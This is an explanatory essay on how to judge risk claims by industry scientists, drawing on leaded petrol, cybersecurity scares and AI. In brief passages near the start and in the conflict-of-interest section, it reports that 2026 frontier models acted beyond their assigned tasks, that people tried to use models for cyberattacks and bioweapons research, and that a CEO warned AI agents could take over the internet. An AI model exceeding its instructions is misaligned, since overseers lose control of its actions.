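# Industry scientists as the main public explainers of a risky technology: how to judge what they say and which rules keep it credible

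## Why the public often learns about a technology's risks from the companies that make it

Company scientists are researchers who work for firms that profit from the technology whose risks they explain. When a technology is new, they are often the public's main source on what could go wrong, because few other people have studied it closely. This is now true of artificial intelligence. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two frontier AI labs (firms that build the most capable AI models), said their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set them. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked people who were trying to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Few people outside the two companies could have discovered much of this themselves.

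The public was learning about technologies' risks from the companies that made them long before AI. In the early 1920s, General Motors and its subsidiaries began promoting tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines knocking. Car exhausts then spread lead, which damages the nervous system, through the cities. For about fifty years the lead industry was the main funder of research on the health effects, and it relied on the scientists it paid to explain that research to government and the public. This account comes from Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. They drafted the first US health rule against leaded petrol, so they are giving their own side of the dispute.

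Exxon's researchers had largely worked out by the late 1970s that burning oil warms the climate, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). The public heard about it chiefly from university and government scientists, while oil companies cast doubt on what those scientists said. In medicine, a drug may harm patients or do nothing for them, and its manufacturer usually pays for the trials whose results doctors read. When biotechnology was new in the 1970s, people feared that gene splicing would create new plagues, alter human evolution or permanently damage the environment, as Berg recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). University biologists like Berg did most of the explaining. Their careers depended on the work, but few of them yet answered to a company. In computer security, a flaw in widely sold software can let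 an intruder in. Software makers preferred to explain such flaws on their own schedule, but the outside researchers who found them often refused to wait.

### How the knowledge collects inside the company

A company tends to meet the harm before anyone else does, because its own staff handle the product first. Asbestos firms were among the first to notice what the fibres did to lungs, since the cases appeared among their employees. The workers who made the first lead additives suffered severe poisoning, and some of them died. (The lead industry blamed them for careless work.)

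Digital products widen this lead because they record what users do as part of their normal operation. A social media firm that removes abusive posts learns how many there are and of what kind. Scientists who work with such data generally do so under non-disclosure agreements and need the firm's approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil companies had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

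Equipment matters too. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that a research group without industry-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier system. Universities can rent machines they don't own, since cloud companies sell access to them, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. But renting a machine does not give researchers access to an unreleased model or to the records of how people use a released one.

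AI specialists go to work for companies because that is where the equipment is. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) reports that the share of AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. A ministry or a newspaper that wants an independent opinion on a new model therefore has fewer people to ask, and some of those have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

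Regulators start late. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a 1925 speech in which Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that almost everyone would be burning leaded petrol by the time the public and the government noticed the danger. He was about right. Before 1970 no US federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. When the new Environmental Protection Agency took up the question in 1971, it gave the work to David Hanson and Kenneth Bridbord, a young doctor, mainly because nobody else was available. Both were in their first full-time jobs, and they issued their rule in December 1973. With AI, regulators have lagged by fewer years, but the technology also changes faster. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarises an international expert review,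 reports that developers often keep control of key information and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law.

### Who is speaking

"The company says it is safe" can refer to claims from three quite different sources: a scientist the company employs, an outside scientist it funds, or the company itself, through its advertising or public relations.

In the 1980s, when New Zealand was considering whether to take lead out of its petrol, David Gething was chief medical officer of Associated Octel, a British maker of lead additives. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* recounts that Octel's staff held discussions with ministers and officials, and that Gething knew one senior energy official well enough to write and ask him about the mood in the ministry. The oil companies, which were major shareholders in Octel, stayed out of the argument and left Octel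 to make the case. A company scientist in Gething's position may know more than anyone else in the discussion, but he cannot easily say in public what his employer would rather he did not.

An outside scientist funded by a company is freer to speak than one it employs, but usually has less data, since the company decides what to share. The money may change what the scientist says, but it can also bias research without changing anyone's mind, an effect Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Suppose ten honest researchers study a product by different methods, and three of the methods tend to miss the harm. A company that funds only the three researchers who use those methods, without interfering in their work, will get more papers that find no harm. In time, those three will also become prominent professors who edit journals and review other people's work. Something like this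 happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective.

The lead industry funded research and could also require researchers to get its approval before publishing. By the early 1970s, the great majority of published studies on leaded petrol favoured the industry, and Hanson struggled to find any scientist who would publicly support a health rule.

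When a company speaks for itself, nobody has to treat what it says as science. The lead industry, for example, advertised the benefits of its products while casting doubt on the harm. Statements by chief executives are harder to classify. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Amodei trained as a physicist, so many listeners probably heard a scientist's forecast. It seems safer to treat such a statement as the company's own, because a chief executive is responsible for how the company does, and then to ask what research supports it.

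### Conflict of interest

All of these speakers have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake, usually financial, that could bias their judgement about what to study, find or say. The most careful definition comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will have undue influence on a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as valid research or the welfare of patients. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition, though the National Academies committee did not think it more corrupting.

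Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it influences anybody. People who are told they have one often take offence and point to their reputation. The committee answers that readers, patients and officials cannot see motives, and that seriously investigating them would be slow and intrusive. Some people make the better reply that others should ignore their finances and judge their results. But most of those who depend on the results cannot judge them, and those who can may not manage it until the damage is done. People can also be influenced without noticing, and small gifts may be enough.

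Saying that a scientist has a conflict of interest is a judgment about their situation and leaves open whether they are honest. In *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) finds the polluters' enablers the most interesting figures in the book. Howard describes them as highly intelligent and often well-meaning scientists and engineers who thought they knew best how to manage the problem.

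A conflict of interest doesn't show whether a speaker is overstating or understating a risk, so it makes sense to ask what the speaker has to gain from an alarming statement as well as from a reassuring one. In September 2026, when stock-market listings were expected for Anthropic and OpenAI, the heads of both companies told the public that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation. Burke (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, asked what they had to gain.

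### Credible and trusted

A speaker is credible, in the sense of deserving belief, to the extent that their statements tend to match the facts, whether or not people trust them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill draws nearly the same distinction between trust and trustworthiness. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she shows the limits of opinion polls about trust by citing a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such polls measure attitudes to a whole profession, so they don't help a patient judge whether a particular doctor is right about a particular drug.

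Suppose Dr Hale has looked after a factory town for years and takes no money from the factory. She tells her patients that the solvent it uses is harmless, because she has never seen anyone it made ill, and they believe her. She is honest but wrong, because the solvent causes a disease that takes twenty-five years to appear and the factory opened only fifteen years ago. Suppose also that Mr Orr, the factory's own chemist, says the well water is clean. The town assumes he is lying, but the water is clean, and he tests it every week by a sound method.

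Both errors are fairly common. O'Neill mentions the professionals who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children because they wrongly believed it was riskier than the disease.

Rule-makers risk aiming at trust because it is easy to measure. A company can raise trust with a well-made report and a likeable scientist without making its statements more accurate. Untrustworthy companies have every reason to try this because, as O'Neill observes, deception fails when people can readily detect it.

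### What the historical record leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about companies' private understanding of risks comes from documents released through lawsuits or leaks. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 studies that used internal company documents. Of these, 350 relied on documents from lawsuits, and 325 were about tobacco. Only about 2% used documents obtained with the company's cooperation. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (Dong and Gagnon, 2025) found just 18 such studies of the chemical industry, of which 15 used lawsuit documents and seven used leaked memos. Seven of the 18 were about a single product, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkillers.

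The archives are very large but not representative. Tobacco lawsuits had released over 47 million pages by the time of *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a 2008 study, and an archive of opioid companies' files held more than 6.6 million documents in February 2026, according to *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*. Companies that nobody sued are missing. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* acknowledges this gap for three firms in its own field. Tobacco companies also destroyed some papers and withheld others as confidential legal advice.

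Honest conduct is also missing from the archives. A company that finds a danger, reports it promptly and fixes it gives nobody much reason to sue, so its memos stay private. Researchers also go to the archives to look for misconduct, and 90% of the studies that Wieland and colleagues found were about how companies promoted themselves and their products. A reader who knows company scientists only through this literature will think worse of them than the facts may warrant.

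Yet plenty of misconduct never reaches the record either. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate how much in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed existing frauds. From the increase in detected fraud, the economists infer that only about a third of corporate frauds come out in normal times. They were counting securities fraud, and the proportion may be quite different for misleading statements about a hazard, but there is little reason to think that all of those come out.

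This makes it hard to say that a rule "worked". The number of scandals depends both on how often companies mislead people and on how often they get caught, so fewer scandals don't necessarily mean that companies are misleading people less. Suppose the companies in an industry mislead the public 30 times in a decade and a third of the cases come out, which makes ten scandals. If a new rule cuts the number of cases to 20 but, by opening company files, raises the share that comes out to three quarters, the number of scandals will rise by half, to 15, even though companies mislead the public a third less often.

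A rule can also lead companies to collect less evidence of risk. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children who used its virual reality headsets, to avoid regulatory trouble. Meta has said that any deletions of data were to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, outsiders will have fewer damaging documents to find, but the children will be no safer.

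A rise or fall in public trust is poor evidence of whether an institution has succeeded or failed. O'Neill notes that British institutions spent twenty or thirty years tightening accountability while polls mostly showed public trust falling, and she suspects that the remedy was wrong. She may be right, but given her own distinction between trust and trustworthiness, the polls cannot show whether the institutions became less trustworthy.

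A large improvement can have several causes. The share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98% between the late 1970s and the turn of the century. The health rule that Bridbord and Hanson drafted deserves some of the credit, but so does a separate rule that required lead-free petrol for new cars to protect their catalytic converters from lead. Stronger evidence for a rule about company statements would come from comparing everything companies found with everything they told the public, before and after the rule, and ideally in a similar industry without such a rule. Complete records of both are rare, so most claims that a rule kept company scientists honest deserve only moderate confidence.

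Someone who has to judge a company scientist's statement, or to write the rules for such statements, would ask the following questions in this order:

1. How far does the public depend on company scientists for what it knows about this risk?
2. Does the speaker gain from reassuring people or from alarming them?
3. Does the public statement match what the company knew internally?
4. If the company had withheld an unfavourable result, would anyone notice?
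5. Who wrote the company's study, and who analysed the data?
6. Who pays the speaker, what does the speaker own, and do readers make good use of that information?
7. Can regulators and outside scientists examine the evidence themselves?
8. Once the company knows of a flaw, how long may it wait before telling the public?
9. What happens to an employee who disagrees, and to a company that makes a false statement?
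10. How does an AI company's report of its own failures stand up to all of these?

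## Measuring how far the public depends on company scientists

To find out how far the public depends on company scientists for what it knows about a risk, a judge can measure four things:

- the share of the people quoted in the news about it who work for the industry
- the share of published research that the industry pays for or writes
- the share of the raw data that the industry holds
- the number of outsiders who could repeat the industry's work

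Quotations and papers are the easiest to count, but raw data and being able to repeat the work usually matter more, as the history of leaded petrol shows.

### Leaded petrol goes on sale

In October 1922, about four months before petrol containing tetraethyl lead went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that the official whose division would have run experiments on the additive objected that they might take a year, and recommended getting the data from the industry. When the surgeon general asked DuPont about the health effects, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that nobody had yet collected any experimental data.

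General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Bureau provided the laboratory and the government's reputation, and agreed not to brief the press. In August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, the new company that sold the additive, asked for the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication, and got it. The company could therefore veto a study that newspapers would report as the government's. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL* that Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, had refused to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more freedom than the company offered.

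In the last week of October 1924, men who made the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and convulse. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 severely ill out of 49 workers. Kovarik puts the Bayway deaths at seven. Workers had also died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. The company's doctor told the *New York Times* that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". New Jersey's labour commissioner said nobody had told him the men were in danger. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol.

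The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests had found no danger to the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American authority on lead poisoning, and other scientists objected that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up.

Counting who was quoted in the argument that followed would have been useful, up to a point. Kovarik found that the *New York Times* quoted industry sources 30% more often than the *New York World*, which quoted university scientists 50% more often than the *Times*. But a count would have misclassified Emery Hayhurst. He worked for Ohio's health department and advised labour activists who opposed leaded petrol, but he was also, without their knowledge, a consultant to Ethyl. He wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the petrol's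 "complete safety".

### Kehoe's rule

On 20 May 1925 the surgeon general held a conference of more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), most of the data came from the companies or from research they had sponsored at the Bureau of Mines. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, nobody should throw out such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". This required critics to prove harm first, whereas Henderson wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before selling it.

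Kehoe's rule has some merit, since nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in all circumstances. Most of the public health experts at the conference also thought it unfair to ban the additive without firm evidence. But that evidence would come mainly from the industry. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, points out that the rule suited Ethyl either way. If leaded petrol was harmless, Ethyl had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the harm during the long time it took to prove so.

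Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated at public expense. The committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol and others who did not, and after seven months it found "no good grounds" for a ban. The study was too short to detect slow poisoning, as the committee warned, which suggests that public money and university scientists are not enough to guarantee a sound answer.

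The committee also depended on Ethyl for a crucial number. To estimate how much lead people would breathe in the street, one member used an Ethyl laboratory's finding that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Independent researchers didn't measure street air until the 1960s, when they found far more lead than he had estimated. Checking only who signed the committee's report would miss this reliance on Ethyl's data.

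The committee urged Congress to pay for further research, but the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay. Sales resumed in 1926, and Kehoe did the research.

### One laboratory for forty years

According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson said in April 1925 that the question was whether the government would listen to scientific experts or let commercial interests override everything else. He did not allow for experts who worked for those interests, as Kehoe did. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director, and the lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except for one dollar a year from the university.

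Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes Kehoe as having an almost complete monopoly on data about lead. Needleman is not neutral, since he studied lead's effects on children and the industry attacked his work. But Kehoe himself made much the same claim in a letter to the university's president, calling his laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject".

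Kehoe could have made his central mistake honestly. At a plant in Dayton, he measured the lead in workers who handled the additive and, for comparison, in workers who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a normal part of the human body, harmless below a certain threshold. Critics objected that the comparison group worked in the same contaminated plant. Kehoe then tested people in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Lead in his chemicals and laboratory air also raised all his readings. A second laboratory with cleaner methods might have caught the error much sooner, but hardly anyone outside the industry was paying for research on lead.

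Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), found the error by accident. He was using lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, and stray lead kept getting into his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water. In 1965 he published a paper estimating that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies and that lead in city air had increased about 2,000 times. He argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and Kehoe recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology.

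In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in the hope of favourable results, and that he told them future scientists would show they were poisoning people. He said the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then declined to renew his research contracts, and some of Caltech's trustees tried to get him fired. His account does not prove that Ethyl was behind the lost contracts, but it does suggest why so few scientists had challenged Kehoe before.

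Kehoe and Patterson both testified in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, and that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive", which was probably true. But his team had taken more of its early air samples at industrial sites, which may have been enough to produce the apparent fall. A week later, Patterson pointed out that figures from the National Air Sampling Network, printed on the back of the same page of data, showed lead in Cincinnati rising. The senators could compare the two sets of figures only because someone other than Kehoe had measured the air.

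By the 1970s almost every country used leaded petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022), a research review, lists millions of premature deaths among the results.

### How the dependence ended

The industry kept its hold on the subject even after Patterson's challenge. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a report on airborne lead from the National Academy of Sciences, the Academy left Patterson and other worried scientists off the committee. It appointed consultants from DuPont, Ethyl and Kehoe's laboratory, and asked a DuPont scientist to write the section on how lead affected adults. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence of harm at low levels.

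The EPA decided not to rely on it. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the agency's rule, recall that they published seven questions, including how dangerous lead dust was to children, and invited scientists anywhere to answer them. By then government scientists were also doing research. A team from the Centers for Disease Control, for example, linked lead in soil and house dust around a smelter in El Paso to lead in the blood of children nearby. The EPA thought Patterson was probably right but avoided resting its case on his work, because his findings were hard to tie to a particular amount of lead in petrol and the industry had attacked them so heavily that a successful court challenge might have brought down the whole rule.

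An environmental group sued to make the EPA decide, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to do so. Ethyl challenged the resulting regulation and won at first, but the full appeals court upheld it in March 1976. The judges held that the Clean Air Act let the agency act before it had proof of actual harm, which ended Kehoe's rule after almost 51 years.

Bridbord and Hanson doubt that the government could have regulated leaded petrol without the new agencies and the Clean Air Act, both dating from around 1970. Independent research probably mattered as much, since an agency with only Kehoe's data would have had little reason to use its legal powers. Some of the proof Kehoe had asked for was also impossible to get while leaded petrol was on sale. Almost all American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could not find a comparison group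 with less. They could identify the effects of lower levels only once lead was being removed from petrol.

### Who gets quoted on AI

The best-known counts of who speaks about AI in the news come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements (summarised later in Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). A third of the sources came from industry and 17% were academics.

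The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of 300 academic AI researchers, the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% who also had an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had never been mentioned.

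In the British half of the sample, academics with industry ties received 57% of the mentions. If the same share applied to the academics quoted in the 2018 study, those without such ties made up only about 7% of all sources. This is a rough lower estimate, because companies tend to hire prominent academics, and the true figure is probably between 7% and 17%. But the researchers identified affiliations from sources such as web pages and CVs, which may not show every grant or consultancy, so Hayhurst might well have passed as independent here too.

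The figures also don't show that industry ties cause news coverage. Technology companies have large press offices, and some of the journalists interviewed admitted writing stories from press releases. But the companies also recruit people who are already famous.

Both studies are out of date, since they predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Nielsen mentions early research on British headlines about generative AI, which swung between promises of solutions to society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. This change in tone may not reflect a change in sources, because AI companies now issue many of the warnings themselves. Anyone who needs a current figure can get a rough one in a few days by listing everyone quoted in a hundred recent articles about the risk in question and looking up who employs and funds each person.

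### Who does the research and who could repeat it

The industry's share of AI research looks small or overwhelming depending on what one counts. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data.

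That 9% certainly understates the industry's role. Researchers on a company's payroll may have no grant to acknowledge, and some leading firms, including OpenAI, mostly publish outside the conferences. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. Industry-funded papers also had more influence than their number suggests. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

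Other counts give much higher figures. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study which found that 59% of papers in top journals on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies. This literature overlaps with AI safety research, but the figure is only a loose guide to company ties in that field. Industry's share of notable new models, nearly 90% in 2024, is the most relevant figure for judging claims about the most capable models, because whoever builds a model decides who may examine it before its release.

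It makes more sense to measure dependence for each claim than for the industry as a whole, because some claims can be checked by many more outsiders than others. Thousands of researchers can test how a released model answers a question, and some can also study its inner workings if the model can be downloaded. Hardly anyone outside the company can check how an unreleased model behaved in internal tests. Patterson, by contrast, could study Greenland ice, deep-sea tuna and ancient mummies without Ethyl's permission.

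Heavy dependence on company scientists is likely to make their mistakes last longer, but it does not show that a given claim is wrong. Kehoe, for instance, was right that lead plants should prevent poisoning among their workers and not just treat it.

### What the public thinks of AI scientists

Americans seem warier of AI scientists than of other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked nationally representative samples of 1,500 to 1,750 adults to rate scientists in 13 respects. The table gives four of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is more favourable.

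| | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

People rated AI scientists almost as competent as other scientists but clearly less trustworthy, and they worried most about unintended consequences. The scores barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

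Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as a group, so their results cannot show whether people distrust the technology or the companies that employ many of its researchers. Either way, people may ignore an accurate warning from the only scientists who can give it.

AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 researchers around the world, carried out in June and July 2024, with surveys of the British public from 2023. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet when asked to pick likely harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

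O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, and they contrast this with the prominence of that risk in the media and in policy. The figure would rise to as much as 9% if it included worries about alignment and control (4%) and about advanced AI (2%), which the team categorized separately. The answers are also more than two years old and predate the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' models acted beyond their instructions.

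The survey's response rate was only 7.6%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Still, it offers some evidence on whether company scientists see the risks differently from other researchers. Those who worked for firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train their models on people's work. Because 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the survey is much better evidence about those researchers than about the company scientists whom the press has tended to quote.

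## Working out whether the speaker gains from reassurance or from alarm

Robert Kehoe's employers made money as long as people thought leaded petrol was safe, so listeners had good reason to discount his reassurances. But some companies make money when people are frightened, so listeners can't assume that a company scientist is always understating the danger.

### The Michelangelo scare

Michelangelo was a computer virus that spread on floppy disks and erased data on 6 March, the artist's birthday. In January 1992 news agencies reported that a computer maker had shipped up to 500 machines carrying it. Within weeks they reported that the virus might be on five million computers.

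That number came from John McAfee, who ran a leading antivirus company and chaired a nonprofit called the Computer Virus Industry Association. According to Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee based it on a study that found the virus on 15% of the computers at 600 sites. He later said he had told reporters "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick".

After 6 March, reporters looking for victims counted only a few thousand affected computers worldwide, including 2,400 that a newspaper had wrongly reported at one college. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th* also puts the total at a few thousand. *Michelangelo fiasco*, Rosenberger's (1992) timeline of the news reports, records that AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee's own estimate fell to 10,000. He counted the victims who had phoned him and guessed that they were 5% of the total, which implies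 about 500 calls.

McAfee's company had sold more than seven million copies of its virus scanner and expected revenue of over $20 million that year. Many news stories left this out or mentioned it only in passing. McAfee replied that he had never contacted a reporter, and that the scare was terrible for business in the short term because people who had not paid for his software kept ringing for help. Even if that is true, the company may still have gained in the longer run.

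He also said the damage was small partly because so many people had taken precautions. Some certainly had. Symantec, a competitor, said more than 250,000 people had obtained its free program for removing the virus. But even if all of them had been infected, they would make up only about a twentieth of the five million. Three days before the virus struck, McAfee was receiving only about 120 reports of infection a day worldwide.

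Knowing who sold antivirus software would not have been enough to pick out the good forecasts. Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, thought a quarter of American PCs, about 15 million, had the virus. Peter Tippett, whose company made antivirus software, said people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch it. Anyone who believed Brunnstein and ignored the antivirus makers would have ended up with the worst forecast. It would have been better to ask each forecaster how they reached their estimate.

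### The trillion-dollar estimate

In January 2009 the company John McAfee had founded announced that businesses worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion to data theft and cybercrime in 2008. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), reporting for ProPublica, found that this number appeared in the press release but not in the study it announced. Technology, marketing and sales staff at the company had multiplied the average loss reported in a survey of about 1,000 executives by the number of similar companies.

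Researchers at Purdue University had analysed the survey for McAfee. One of them, Jackie Rees Ulmer, saw the figure in a draft of the press release a few days before its release and told the company she was concerned. McAfee says Purdue never told it that the data could not support the figure. President Obama repeated the figure in a speech that May. Melissa Hathaway, who led the government review that cited it, had been comfortable with it because it seemed to come from Purdue.

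*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why surveys of cybercrime losses tend to overestimate them even when the people running the surveys are honest. If 1,000 people stand in for a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much people can exaggerate. In a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of about 5,000 people, two dubious answers would have roughly tripled the estimate if the staff had not thrown them out.

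Self-reported losses are less reliable when few people are victims. If 1% of the population has suffered a crime and another 1% habitually make things up, as many as half of the reported losses may be invented. Florêncio and Herley found recent estimates of the cost of cybercrime ranging from $560 million to $1 trillion.

A company that sells protection can benefit from such a survey without falsifying it, by checking a number that is too high less carefully than one that is too low. McAfee later paid the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to make a more careful estimate, which came to about $100 billion a year, according to TechZone360's *McAfee-Sponsored CSIS Study Links Cybercrime to Job Loss* (2013). That figure seems to cover only the United States, so it can't be compared directly with the trillion-dollar figure.

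Florêncio and Herley were also company scientists. They worked for Microsoft, whose software criminals often attacked, so a lower estimate may have suited their employer. But it hardly matters who paid them, because anyone can redo their multiplication.

### How much a warning should change one's mind

Suppose a company's scientists assess 100 possible dangers, of which 20 are real. A listener who knows only this should think that each has a 20% chance of being real. Suppose also that the company warns the public about 90% of the real dangers, or 18 of them.

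The value of its warnings then depends on how often it warns about harmless things. If it warns about 10% of them, it will issue 8 false warnings along with the 18 true ones, so a warning raises the chance of danger to 18 in 26, or 69%. If the company gains from alarm and warns about 60% of them, it will issue 48 false warnings. The chance is then only 18 in 66, or 27%, so the listener learns very little from a warning.

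A company that gains from reassurance has the opposite effect. It might admit to only 6 of the 20 real dangers and almost never warn about something harmless.

| | Warnings about the 20 real dangers | Warnings about the 80 harmless things | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom gives false warnings | 18 | 8 | 69% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 18 | 48 | 27% | 6% |
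| Gains from reassurance | 6 | 1 | 86% | 15% |

When the reassuring company says there is nothing to worry about, the listener should barely relax, because the chance of danger falls only from 20% to 15%. But when it warns of danger, the listener should take the warning very seriously.

Nobody knows these rates for a real company. People who disagree about AI companies' warnings often disagree about the false-warning rate without saying so. Even at 27%, a warning can be worth checking if the danger is bad enough.

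### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have tested whether people adjust for what a speaker stands to gain. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about prosecutors' powers and told them it came from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

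Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at the reasons in 1978. Their subjects read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could clean up quickly and risk financial trouble, or slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the quick clean-up. Some subjects learned that he had worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmentalists. The psychologists also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

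According to the summary in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), the speech was more persuasive when it went against the lawyer's background or his audience's wishes. When he told his audience what it wanted to hear, subjects thought him insincere. When the speech matched his background as an old ally of the environmentalists, they thought he meant what he said but had a one-sided view of the facts. The psychologists called the first reporting bias and the second knowledge bias, and a company scientist can have either or both.

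The effect does not always appear. Wood mentions a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well. She also suspects that the effect might disappear when a speaker's position is very far from the listener's own, because the listener may refuse to believe that the facts could have led anyone to it. Predictions of human extinction may well be that far from what listeners believe.

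These experiments measured whether speakers were persuasive, not whether they were right. If people find statements against interest convincing, a company has a reason to make statements that only appear to go against its interest.

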